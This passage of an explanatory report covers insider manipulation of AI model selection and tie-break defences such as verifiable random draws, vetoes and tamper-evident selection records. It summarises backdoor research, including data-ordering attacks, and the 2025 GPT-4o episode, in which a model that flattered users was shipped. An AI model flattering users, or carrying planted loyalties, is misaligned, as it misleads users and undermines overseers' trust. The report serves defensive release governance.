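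*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) also provides evidence from deep networks trained in the usual way, though without any proof of undetectability. A network learns from its data in small batches, normally in random order. The researchers controlled which genuine examples the network saw and when, without altering any of them. In an image classifier, this planted a trigger that worked 91% of the time, with wide variation between runs, if the attacker could see the model during training, and 68% of the time if not. Altering the training data in the conventional way achieved 99%. Honest random orders would almost never produce such a trigger, so a reviewer who treats data order as harmless randomness would badly underestimate what an insider could do with it.

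*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. In that setting, even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled components, which would look odd in a normal release. None of these results shows that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model by changing only its random numbers.

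Goldwasser and colleagues suggest certifying the randomness. The customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it generated them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly so that no single dishonest server controls them. Proving that a whole training run was done honestly would take far more computation than the run itself.

Checking the starting weights takes much less work. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated a pretraining run from its original seed, the starting weights were bit-for-bit identical. A developer that records the seed and uses a standard generator can therefore recreate the starting weights and compare them with the ones the run used. An insider could still try many seeds and keep a favourite, but that is ordinary selection, so the limits for N candidates apply.

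## Choosing among tied candidates

The limits in the last section apply to someone who can choose any of the tied candidates. A team can remove most of that freedom by adopting a tie-break rule, a procedure for picking one model from the tied set. The team could keep the last checkpoint, run a fresh test, average the tied models, draw one at random, or ask people who don't know which model is which. In the examples below, ten candidates are tied and one has a quirk that an insider wants to ship, which the insider can always do if given a free choice.

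### Keep the last checkpoint

This rule needs no extra testing, and evidence from short fine-tuning runs suggests that it loses almost no accuracy. Anyone with the training log can check that the team followed it. The rule leaves nothing to decide at the release meeting, so a trusted engineer's mild preference can't determine the choice.

The decision to stop training is the weak point. An insider running it could privately measure the trait at each saved step, stop when it is high, and blame a shortage of computing power, the Olmo team's actual reason for stopping. A training team should therefore fix the number of steps before the run begins, and someone outside the run should approve any early stop.

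Keeping the last checkpoint is a good way to reduce each run to one candidate, but the team also needs a way to choose between runs. If it has trained three seeds on each of two data mixtures, it still has six last checkpoints. It could name one run in advance as the main one, but an insider could then blame a hardware fault and promote another.

### Score the candidates on a new test

The team can hold back a test that nobody has run on any candidate, announce that the highest score wins, and run it once. Somebody has to write good questions, and the team can't reuse the test this way because people who have seen its results can use them to choose candidates. Managers will probably accept this rule more easily than a lottery because it seems to reward quality.

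Among tied candidates, though, luck will decide much of the result. This does no harm if nobody can predict or influence it, because an insider then has about a one-in-ten chance of getting the candidate they want. But an insider who writes the test and can also run the candidates could learn the result beforehand. They could draft ten versions of the test, try all the candidates on each, and submit a version that their preferred candidate wins. If the ten results were independent, this would work about 65% of the time.

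The people who write the questions should therefore have no access to the candidates. Even if nobody cheats, the test can still reward the quirk. For example, if an AI model grades the answers and scores flattering ones higher, the most flattering candidate will tend to win.

### Average the tied models

A team can avoid choosing by averaging the weights of all the tied models equally, if they come from the same pretrained model. The only extra work is testing the result. If a trait changes in proportion to the weights, a lean in one of ten models shrinks to a tenth of its size, so a candidate that recommends a supplier 6 points more often than the other nine would leave the average only 0.6 points above them. Chance differences also partly cancel. If unbiased candidates have a spread of 2 points, the average of ten independent ones has a spread of about 0.6.

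However, traits don't always change in proportion, so the team has to repeat every gate and trait test on the merged model. It also has to decide in advance what to do if the model fails, so that the choice doesn't again depend on who is present.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a related warning in *Allocation Multiplicity* about combining the predictions of equally good models, which is different from averaging their weights. In their case study of healthcare allocation, the combined models did not represent the full range of equally good ways to choose patients, so an average can have its own bias.

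An insider can also influence what goes into the average. If four of the ten models are neighbouring checkpoints from the run with the 6-point lean, the average keeps about 2.4 points of it. Giving each run equal weight prevents this. Planted variants are harder to dilute, because someone who knows that ten models will be weighted equally could make the doctored change ten times as large. Such a model would probably fail a gate, so the team should average only models that have passed every gate on their own.

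### Draw one at random

If the candidates are tied, choosing one at random doesn't lower expected quality. It also keeps the insider from gaining an advantage from a larger pool. If honest training gives each candidate a rare quirk with probability p, the randomly chosen model has it with probability p, however many candidates there are. In the running example, where one of ten candidates is known to have the quirk, the chance is 10%.

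Jain and colleagues, who include Kathleen Creel, discuss a proposal by Creel and Hellman that organisations should choose at random among equally good models. Creel and Hellman's concern was fairness, because if every employer used the same model, the same applicants would lose out everywhere. They call a model arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes, and by that definition no model in a tied set is arbitrary.

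This defence works only if the candidates are really tied. In the earlier example with scores of 80.6, 80.3 and 79.9, drawing at random would lose a third of a point on average compared with taking the top score, and less if the top score was partly luck. The loss could be serious if the margin for calling a tie is too wide.

It is harder to prove to other people that a draw was fair. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has dealt with this problem for years, because it picks ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from about 100 volunteers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes how to do this so that anyone can check the result. Adapted to a release, the procedure looks like this:

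1. **Fix the method.** Before training ends, write down how the team will form the tied set, which public random value it will use, when that value will appear, and what happens if it doesn't.
2. **Freeze the list.** Number the tied candidates and record the checksum of each. Add a long random string so that outsiders can't guess the contents. Then compute a hash of the whole file (a fingerprint, like a checksum) and publish it or lodge it with an outside auditor.
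3. **Wait** for the public random value.
4. **Compute the result.** Join the random value to the published hash and hash the two together. Treat the output as a large whole number, divide it by the number of candidates, and add one to the remainder. That is the number of the winning candidate.
5. **Let others repeat it.** Give the list, the random string and the calculation to everyone entitled to check the draw, with a deadline for complaints. Eastlake suggests a week or so.

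With ten candidates, the remainder is simply the last digit of the large number. If it ends in 7, the team releases candidate 8.

The random value has to appear after the list is frozen. If the team hashed the list alone, whoever prepared it could reorder the candidates or change the random string until the hash selected the candidate they wanted. That would take ten attempts on average, which a laptop can do in far less than a second.

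Eastlake recommends government lotteries as the source of randomness and advises against stock prices, because mergers and trading suspensions have left people arguing about which figure to use. He also says the last source to appear should supply much of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with a little influence over it could work out which value would give the result they want.

Today a team could use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to use the NIST (US standards institute) beacon, which releases 512 random bits every minute. Combining several sources gives a random result if at least one is truly random, although Eastlake's warning still applies if the operator of the last source can see the others first. *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) cautions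 against taking "verifiably random" numbers from Bitcoin, in case a later study shows someone could have manipulated them.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a more elaborate version called NoCherry, for auditors who inspect a sample of a private dataset and want to know that the owner didn't choose the sample. The owner sends a signed list of hashes of all the items to several independent servers. A beacon run jointly by many organisations emits a value every three seconds, and the value due two rounds after the owner signs the list decides the sample. The servers reject a list that arrives too late. An auditor can trust the draw if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the beacon's operators collude to control it.

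A release team could use the same method to draw a model while keeping its candidates private. It could also use the method for the new test described above, by committing to a large pool of secret questions and using the beacon to select which ones count.

A fair draw gives every candidate on the list an equal chance, but it can't show that the list was right. If the insider drops five of the nine ordinary candidates before the team freezes the list, the chance of drawing a model with the quirk rises from 10% to 20%. Adding four neighbouring checkpoints that share the quirk instead raises it to 36%. The team can prevent the second trick by drawing a run first and then a checkpoint within that run.

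### Redraws

Suppose somebody can cancel the draw without giving a reason. The insider accepts the quirky candidate if it comes up and otherwise asks for another draw. If the second draw is among the remaining nine, the chance of shipping the quirk is

1/10 + (9/10 × 1/9) = 20%

If the rejected candidate goes back on the list, the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. So one unexplained redraw roughly doubles the insider's chances, and four redraws without replacement raise them to 50%.

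Secret redraws are worse. Karamuk and colleagues consider a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which an auditor inspects 100. If the owner draws the sample once, it has a 35% chance of missing every bad item. Secretly drawing five times and showing the auditor the best result raises that chance to 88%.

Their remedy is to agree on a name for the draw beforehand. Each honest server accepts only one list under that name, and the auditor asks the servers directly which list they hold, so the owner can't discard a bad draw and blame a technical fault. However, a genuine fault at one server also fails the audit. A developer could similarly register one draw per release with an outside party and agree that a missing result counts as a failed draw.

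People can also have honest reasons for wanting a redraw. In 2006, Andrew Lange, the chair of the IETF's nominations committee, published the list of volunteers late, and the list included a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board, who was ineligible. The draw didn't pick that person, and Lange thought the harm was minimal, but he announced that he would remove the name and run the draw again with new numbers to remove any doubt. Farber (2006) circulated the announcement to a wider mailing list as *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*.

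Brian Carpenter thought a reset was the only way to be certain of an unbiased selection. Klensin (2006) objected in *Re*, his reply to Carpenter on the IETF's mailing list, that a second draw is unbiased only if the decision to hold it is made before anyone has seen the first. The blog post *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006) describes a dilemma, because the flaws meant that whoever compiled the list for the first draw could have biased it, but a reset created a precedent for repeating a draw until it gave an acceptable outcome.

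Eastlake's procedure already covered ineligible names. The organiser should never alter a published list. If the draw picks someone ineligible, the organiser skips that person and takes the next name the same calculation produces.

The drawback for a release is that anyone can work out which candidate comes second once the random value is public. An insider whose favourite is second knows that a single successful objection will ship it, and can keep quiet in every other case. Drawing the replacement with a new public value is better, because nobody then knows who will benefit from an objection. An insider whose objections always succeed still gets the quirk shipped 20% of the time, but has to object in nine releases out of ten, which colleagues would notice. Eastlake's 2024 draft to replace the 2004 procedure also moves in this direction by adding optional further rounds whose results stay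 unpredictable.

### Shopping for a rule

The person who writes a rule may have a great deal of discretion even when the people who apply it have none. Cryptographers have demonstrated this with elliptic curves, the equations behind much of the encryption on the internet. Users of a standard curve rely on constants that its designers published. A designer who secretly knew of a weakness that affects one curve in a million could search for a weak curve and publish it as the standard.

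Some standards try to prevent this with "verifiably random" constants. The designer publishes a starting value, called a seed, and derives the constant by hashing it. Nobody can work backwards from a desired constant to a seed, so the constant looks safe from manipulation.

*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) showed that a designer can give a cryptographic curve a chosen property by trying many seeds. The paper is written as mock advice to a saboteur. As a harmless substitute for a secret weakness, the researchers tried seed after seed to find curves with a constant that begins with the characters BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in 4.3 billion. One of their three curves took less than seven hours to find on 41 graphics cards, and it passed the standard security checks. The group, which calls itself the BADA55 Research Team, notes on its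 website that users who verify such a curve are checking only a hash calculation, which would succeed even if the designer had used no randomness.

Sceptics had already asked designers to replace unexplained seeds with natural constants such as π. Bernstein and colleagues got round this as well, because the designer still has to choose the constant, which of its digits to use, the hash function and what to do when the first attempt fails. They allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten hash functions, nine ways of including a counter, and a few options at each remaining step, which gave about a million procedures in total. This time they wanted the characters BADA55 to appear anywhere in the resulting constant, which has a probability of about 1 in 136,000, and quite a few of the procedures produced it. One that they present in full starts from the cosine of 1 and looks tidy and sensible.

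Simpler rules don't solve the problem. Some designers advocate taking the first constant that meets a list of criteria, without hashing. Bernstein and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of plausible variations of one such method, because a designer can adjust the criteria and the meaning of "first". In their experience, people who see one procedure notice only a few of the choices behind it and can't believe there are a million alternatives.

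Someone choosing among ten tied models needs far less luck than a one-in-136,000 chance. A team might reasonably set its margin at 1, 1.5 or 2 points, weight its tests in four ways, and then take the earliest checkpoint, the latest, the top scorer or the one with the shortest answers. It might or might not count checkpoints from the same run separately. These options give 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 96 rules, all easy to defend. Many would pick the same model, but even if the 96 rules were equivalent to only 22 independent ones, an insider who knew which candidate had the quirk would have a 90% chance of finding a rule that picked it.

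The best defence is to fix the rule before the candidates exist, when nobody knows which will have the quirk. A team can reuse the rule from its previous release and require someone outside the training team to approve any change before training starts. Fixing the rule early doesn't help against predictable trends. If models become more flattering as training continues, anyone can foresee that a rule favouring the latest checkpoint will tend to pick a more flattering model. A random draw has fewer settings that matter, since the numbering of candidates and the choice of hash function are harmless if the team fixes them before the random value appears.

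A developer that relies on outsiders to recompute its draw should also name a person who will do so. Brainpool, a German consortium, published its curves in 2005 with a procedure that was supposed to let anyone regenerate them. Bernstein and colleagues tried the procedure and found that it didn't produce any of the standard curves below 512 bits, though a different one published a few years later did. They found no sign that anybody had noticed the mismatch, which suggests that nobody had done the calculation.

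### Judges who don't know which model is which

None of these rules will reveal a problem that the tests missed, but people might notice it. A panel whose members didn't train the candidates can read unlabelled answers from each and pick the candidate they prefer. This takes staff time, but without labels the judges can't favour a model for its name or the team that made it.

Judges may be able to identify a candidate even when its label is hidden. A program can tell small models from different pretraining runs apart by their refusals, and a person who has spent hours with one candidate may recognise its habits. An insider could tell a friendly judge which phrase to look for, or identify the model by asking a question they already know how it answers. The panel should therefore use prompts that other people chose and see the candidates in a new order each time. It would probably still miss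 a product preference, because a judge who reads one good answer recommending a supplier has no reason to think it odd.

Judges can also prefer what is wrong with a model, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers created many versions of an update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the finalists to different groups of some of its users and comparing their responses. This is close to a blind choice by outsiders on a very large scale.

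The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried each version in conversation, and a member of that team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

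OpenAI launched HH anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured flattery. The update had good scores and good user results, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to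 launch it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call".

Human judgement caught something that the gates and the user test had both missed, which is a good reason not to leave everything to a fixed rule. A random draw among the finalists might have avoided HH, but only by luck, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the other finalists behaved. This is only one case, though, and it became famous because the testers were right. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

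If the testers had won the argument, the file would show that the company rejected HH, which had passed its gates and won its user test, because some employees thought it felt wrong. An insider who wanted to block HH because another finalist favoured a particular supplier could have produced the same file.

OpenAI's actual decision has the same problem. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about training methods, says that a surprising number of respected people he knows thought the flattery was deliberate and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and calls it a simple error in training and evaluation. He is probably right, since OpenAI's explanation is detailed and makes the company look bad. But the release decision alone couldn't settle which side was right.

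### A veto with reasons

OpenAI responded by promising to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block launches based on human judgement even when the user tests looked good. That gives the testers the veto they lacked in April. A team needs to limit what a veto can do so that nobody misuses it.

A veto should only remove a candidate, and the tie-break rule should choose the replacement. The timing of vetoes also affects the insider's chance of shipping the quirk. The table shows this chance if the insider can veto some of the other nine candidates, either before the draw or one at a time after seeing each result.

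| Vetoes available | All used before the draw | Used after each unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |

The team should finish its conversational testing and hear objections before it freezes the list and holds the draw, because nobody can use a veto to target the winner until the winner is known. If a serious fault comes to light after the draw, the team will still have to act on it, but late vetoes should be rare and require senior approval from outside the training team.

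Every veto also needs a reason that someone else can test. "It feels off" is enough reason to investigate a candidate, but not to reject it. The objector should name the behaviour and give prompts that show it, and a colleague should then run those prompts on all the tied candidates with the labels hidden. In the GPT-4o case, the colleague would have asked each finalist to assess a collection of bad business ideas and counted how often it praised them. If HH had praised far more of them than the others did, the team would have had measured evidence for the veto. The team would also have had to reject any other finalist that did as badly, even one the objector liked.

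This makes a dishonest veto harder, because the stated fault has to be real and the insider's favourite must not share it. A dishonest veto is still possible, because any two models differ in something, and someone with time to search will find a respectable complaint about most of them. A useful safeguard is to allow a veto only if the team would refuse to release the model even if it were the only candidate. HH meets that standard, as OpenAI's reversal showed. A model that uses slightly too many bullet points would still be acceptable to release, so it should stay in the draw.

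The team should log the objections it rejects as well as the vetoes it accepts. OpenAI and the reporters differ slightly on what the testers raised. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag flattery, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. A dated objection with examples would have made clear what the testers had raised, and might have changed the decision.

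Finally, the team has to decide beforehand what happens if vetoes remove every candidate. The obvious choice is to keep the model already in service, which gives the insider nothing new but isn't always safe. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March with gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had by then said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too flattering.

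## Recording and disclosing the choice

A tie-break rule protects a release only if somebody can later check that the team followed it. That requires a selection record, which preserves the candidates, scores, reasons and approvals behind the release. If users complain that the model favours some company, the record may also be an honest team's only evidence that nobody steered the choice.

### What the record holds

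The record starts with a plan that the team writes before training. The plan names the runs the team intends to make, the gates, the tests that count and their weights, the margin for a tie, the tie-break rule, and who may approve a change. The team then adds:

- the complete list of candidates described earlier, including each one's test results
- each departure from the plan, with its date, the reason and the person who approved it
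- every objection, accepted or rejected, with the prompts that support it
- who proposed the release, who reviewed it and who authorised it
- where the rejected candidates' weights are, and when the team may delete them.

Researchers who audit public models already keep similar lists. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test for whether someone has removed a model's refusals. Its manifest lists each checkpoint's source, exact version, recipe, test date, and whether the researchers included it. The test needs an original model for comparison, and the researchers advise against accepting one from the person under audit and recommend a checksum signed by the publisher. For the same reason, the checksums in a selection record should come directly from the storage system, not from whoever is arguing for a candidate.

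The record should also include tests that didn't work. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of a technical flaw in language models, lists every attempted checkpoint that couldn't be audited, with the reason. It also accepts a clean result only if the same test catches a fault planted in the same checkpoint. A release team could do this with its trait tests by instructing a candidate to favour one supplier and checking that the score moves. Without this check, a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was broken.

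### A record for four candidates

In this invented example, the plan was to do three post-training runs of 3,000 steps each, with different seeds, and average their final checkpoints equally.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Run 1, seed 11, step 3,000 | Run 2, seed 12, step 3,000 | Equal average of A and B | Run 3, seed 13, step 1,900 |
| Checksum (first characters) | 7c1e | b04a | 3f92 | e8d5 |
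| Unsafe requests fulfilled (limit 3%) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Score on 10,000 questions | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| Points behind the top score, with 90% interval | 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7) | 0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) | – | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Recommends the main supplier | 24% | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| Outcome | Tied | Tied, released | Tied | Failed the safety gate |

The rest of the record reads:

- **Plan, 2 March.** Margin of 1.5 points. Random draw among tied candidates, using a public random value due on 20 April. Copy lodged with an outside auditor.
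- **Departure, 28 March.** A hardware fault stopped run 3 at step 1,900. The team didn't restart it and averaged only the two finished runs. The head of infrastructure approved.
- **Objection, 16 April.** A tester reported that B recommends the main supplier too often. A colleague confirmed the difference with the labels hidden. The review panel rejected the veto because it would have released B if B had been the only candidate.
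- **List frozen, 17 April.** A, B and C, in that order.
- **Draw, 20 April.** Remainder 1, so the second candidate, B.
- **Approvals, 22 April.** Proposed by the post-training lead, reviewed by the safety and security teams, authorised by the chief scientist.
- **Retention.** All four sets of weights, until five years after B leaves service.

B leans towards the supplier by 3 to 5 points more than the other candidates, so choosing it would look like steering to someone who had only the scores. With the record, a reviewer can see that B had a one-in-three chance in a draw that nobody controlled, and that the team discussed the lean beforehand. The reviewer should still ask about the hardware fault, because B's chance would have been one in four if run 3 had finished and its final checkpoint had tied.

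Keeping the rejected weights matters because a quirk is visible only by comparison with sibling checkpoints, and nobody can test a deleted checkpoint from its checksum. Storage is also cheap. A model with 32 billion weights takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sixty checkpoints take under 4 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs less than $80 a month. For a model with a trillion weights, it would cost about $2,400 a month.

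### Banerjee's three safeguards

In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, the 2025 essay discussed at the start, Dave Banerjee also proposes ways to stop someone from persuading colleagues to adopt a compromised model. The first is an audit trail that nobody can alter, showing who proposed, reviewed and authorised each new model, the technical reasons, and the results of alignment tests. The second is sign-off by independent teams, including alignment, security and product. The third is a regular review of past decisions, which outside auditors can also check.

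In an unalterable log, each entry usually includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. This doesn't stop an insider who can replace the whole log with a new one whose links all match. The documentation for *checkpoint.rs* in quipu_core, a logging program, describes this attack and a remedy. The program signs a summary of the log at intervals, and the operator sends each summary somewhere the insider can't reach, such as another organisation's server. A rewritten log would then not match those summaries. Even a perfect log can't preserve a candidate that an engineer never entered.

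Sign-off has a similar weakness. If the post-training team prepares the comparison and leaves out two candidates, three other teams will sign the same incomplete table. One of those teams should therefore build the candidate list independently, using records from the computing cluster and the weight storage. Banerjee also suggests that several teams contribute their best methods to one shared post-training process, so that no single group controls the new model. That makes it harder to plant a bias, but somebody will still have to choose among the many checkpoints the shared process saves.

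Periodic reviewers with ten records can see patterns that a single release meeting can't reveal, such as the same person repeatedly proposing departures or a trait moving the same way each time. The reviews also need the old models, and Banerjee advises companies never to delete the weights of retired ones.

The cost depends mostly on how much detail the team keeps. Banerjee and Aarne describe a much fuller record, which could include the weights before and after every training step, along with the gradients, settings, random seeds and data. They expect "major storage bottlenecks". For the Olmo team's 2,300-step reinforcement learning run, the weights alone would take about 147 terabytes. A pretraining run of 100,000 steps on a model of that size would need 6.4 petabytes, or about $128,000 a month at the same price. That detail could help an investigator look for planted changes. The saved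 checkpoints are enough to check how the team chose which one to release, because the team can only release a checkpoint it saved.

The effect on speed is harder to estimate. Banerjee expects security measures like these to impose a "non-negligible productivity tax" and thinks the main obstacle is putting them into practice, not inventing them. A team that logs results automatically would spend little extra time on the record, but independent sign-off could delay a release by days while a competitor is racing to release first. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, adds that what to log is difficult to decide and depends on the use. A team under pressure will probably skip whatever needs manual entry, usually the reasons for its choice.

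### The duty to search in lending and hiring

People in lending and hiring have the longest experience with what disclosure about a chosen model can prove. Researchers in these fields often call the Rashomon effect, described earlier, model multiplicity. For example, two credit models can each be right about 80% of applicants, yet one approves a much larger share of men than of women while the other approves similar shares of both.

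The choice of checkpoint matters in practice because, under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a policy can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. The plaintiff first shows that the policy disadvantages a protected group. The firm can then defend the policy as necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the business with less harm.

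Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the firm should have to look for that alternative before it deploys a model. A model can hardly be "necessary" if an equally accurate and less discriminatory one was available. The firm also has the data and already tries many versions to improve accuracy, so comparing their disparities adds little work, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the other versions.

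Upstart, a lending company, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried different combinations of inputs and settings, and found models that performed comparably with smaller disparities. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) reports that its method reliably detects such alternatives in consumer-finance data.

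The duty is still more an argument than a settled rule. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praises the proposal but notes its proponents' concession that their reading of the law isn't yet broadly adopted. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, although an executive order can't repeal the statutes.

To make the search these scholars want, a firm would use the same method as an insider, measuring a trait across equally good models and keeping the one that leans the desired way. Unlike the insider, the firm would declare the trait and could defend the goal. A release team that prefers the less flattering of two tied models is doing something similar, and should list flattery as a selection criterion in its plan before it sees any results.

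A good record can also create legal risk. Black and colleagues point out that a less discriminatory model that a firm found and rejected could be evidence against it. That is sensible in court, but it gives a cautious legal department a reason to discourage trait tests or delete the losing candidates. An insider could support such a deletion policy without appearing self-interested. A retention period fixed before training rules out that policy, and a rule that counted missing records against the firm would weaken the legal department's motive.

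Measured scores can't settle which alternative a firm should have chosen. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that someone who has the data can almost always construct a model that beats the original on both accuracy and disparity. In their extreme example, a rule memorises the right answers for past applicants and approves every new one. It is perfectly accurate on past applicants and has no disparity among new ones, but would be useless to a lender. Excluding such models requires judging whether an alternative would work on future applicants, so Laufer and colleagues argue for a standard of "reasonableness".

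Critics would face the same problem if they judged a release against a model trained after the team made its choice. A critic with the published test questions could produce a model that scores higher and is less biased. A fair comparison uses candidates that existed when the team chose, and the team's list is the best evidence of what those were.

### When a model looks fair only on the reported test

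Disclosed fairness results can also mislead. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) is named for the practice of searching through models until one looks non-discriminatory on a particular sample. The term is short for discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries analyses until one gives a significant result. D-hacking can happen by accident.

They trained four common types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software that tries to equalise approval rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. In a separate experiment, they trained models on one area of Boston and tested them on another. The table gives the gap in approval rates, in percentage points.

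| Type of model | Average over ten divisions | One favourable division | Area used for training | Another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model type by a factor of about two, but on one of the ten divisions it was the fairest. A firm could report only that division, and the result would be genuine. In the second experiment, every gap grew when the models were tested on applicants from the other area, and the gap for logistic regression more than tripled.

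*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a related trick, in which a firm tests a model against many definitions of fairness and publishes only the ones it passes. A release team could similarly mislead readers by reporting that a model has no lean towards a supplier, based only on the set of prompts or the way of counting recommendations that gave that answer. Black and colleagues recommend that developers document every analysis they run, register their fairness tests in advance, and let customers check fairness on their own data. Customer checks are useful because a developer's prompts may be very different from a customer's.

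### How much freedom an auditor leaves

Chou and colleagues measured how much freedom a motivated party, such as a vendor of hiring software or a company defending a lawsuit, has under different kinds of disclosure. Such a party can't risk an outright lie, but it can describe a choice vaguely as "model search".

To measure picking, they defined reach as the share of people for whom at least one near-equal model reverses the decision of an honestly chosen reference model. On four public datasets, they varied the tolerance, which is how far a model's error could exceed the reference's. They then repeated the test with extra checks on how well the models rank people, how accurate their stated probabilities are and, where the data recorded group membership, how differently the models treat groups.

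| What the model predicts | People tested | Reach at 0.1% | Reach at 1% | Reach at 1% with extra checks | Reach at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 1,899 | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Rearrest within two years | 563 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Income above $50,000 | 9,761 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Credit risk, German bank | 200 | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

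Each person may need a different model to reverse their decision, so these figures don't mean that a single model could reverse half the German bank's decisions. This suits a party in a dispute over one loan, who needs only one such model. The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. For home-equity credit, raising it from 1% to 5% increased the reach almost fivefold, so a party also benefits from arguing for a wider margin here. At a 1% tolerance, the extra checks reduced the reach by between about a quarter and two-fifths.

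The wildfire estimate mentioned at the start is an average over many cases, which is harder to move. Chou and colleagues calculated it as

attributable share = 1 − p₁ / p₀

where p₀ is the observed rate of extreme growth, 2.12% of fire days, and p₁ is the rate that the model predicts for a pre-industrial climate. The reference model gave 0.32, so climate change accounts for about a third of the risk. Models within the 1% tolerance gave anything from −0.11 to 0.48, and a negative value would mean that climate change had made extreme growth less likely. With the extra checks, picking could no longer produce a negative value, but it could still bring the estimate down to 0.01. Direct editing had a far wider range, from −15.3 to 1.0, though no expert would believe the lower figure. The extra checks prevented editing from reversing the sign as well.

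They also tested Reconcile, a method that compares two models where they disagree and corrects whichever fits the real outcomes worse. In the rearrest data, 31% of people still had a reversed decision after Reconcile when the rival model was chosen adversarially, compared with 7.5% when it was chosen arbitrarily. Part of that gap exists because an arbitrary model often agrees with the reference model to begin with. Still, whoever chooses the rival model keeps some advantage even when the procedure for resolving disagreements is neutral.

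Proof of training, a technique for showing that a certain run produced a certain model, can expose edits to the model but not how the developer chose it from the candidates. Disclosing code and data has the same limit.

Registering a plan in advance is the one disclosure that does expose picking, but Chou and colleagues think it suits one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial, better than products that change constantly and whose goals may shift. For those products they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a court can judge a disputed decision using the model that made it. Their doubt about registration is reasonable for a lender that retrains every week, but less persuasive for a release team, which needs to commit only to the rule for one release and can record any departure from it.

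### How far the results apply to language models

All the experiments used tabular data, and Chou and colleagues say that language models may behave differently. Their proof about editing covers models that produce one number from a weighted sum of internal features. Changing those weights can reverse one prediction and leave every other scored prediction unchanged only if the cases' features are linearly independent, meaning that no case's features are a weighted sum of the others'. This requires at least as many features as distinct cases.

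The guarantee doesn't carry over to language models. Their last layer typically has a few thousand features, so a 10,000-question test already violates the condition, and they also choose among many thousands of possible words at each step. An insider can still edit a language model by changing earlier layers or fine-tuning it, and doesn't need every other answer to stay identical.

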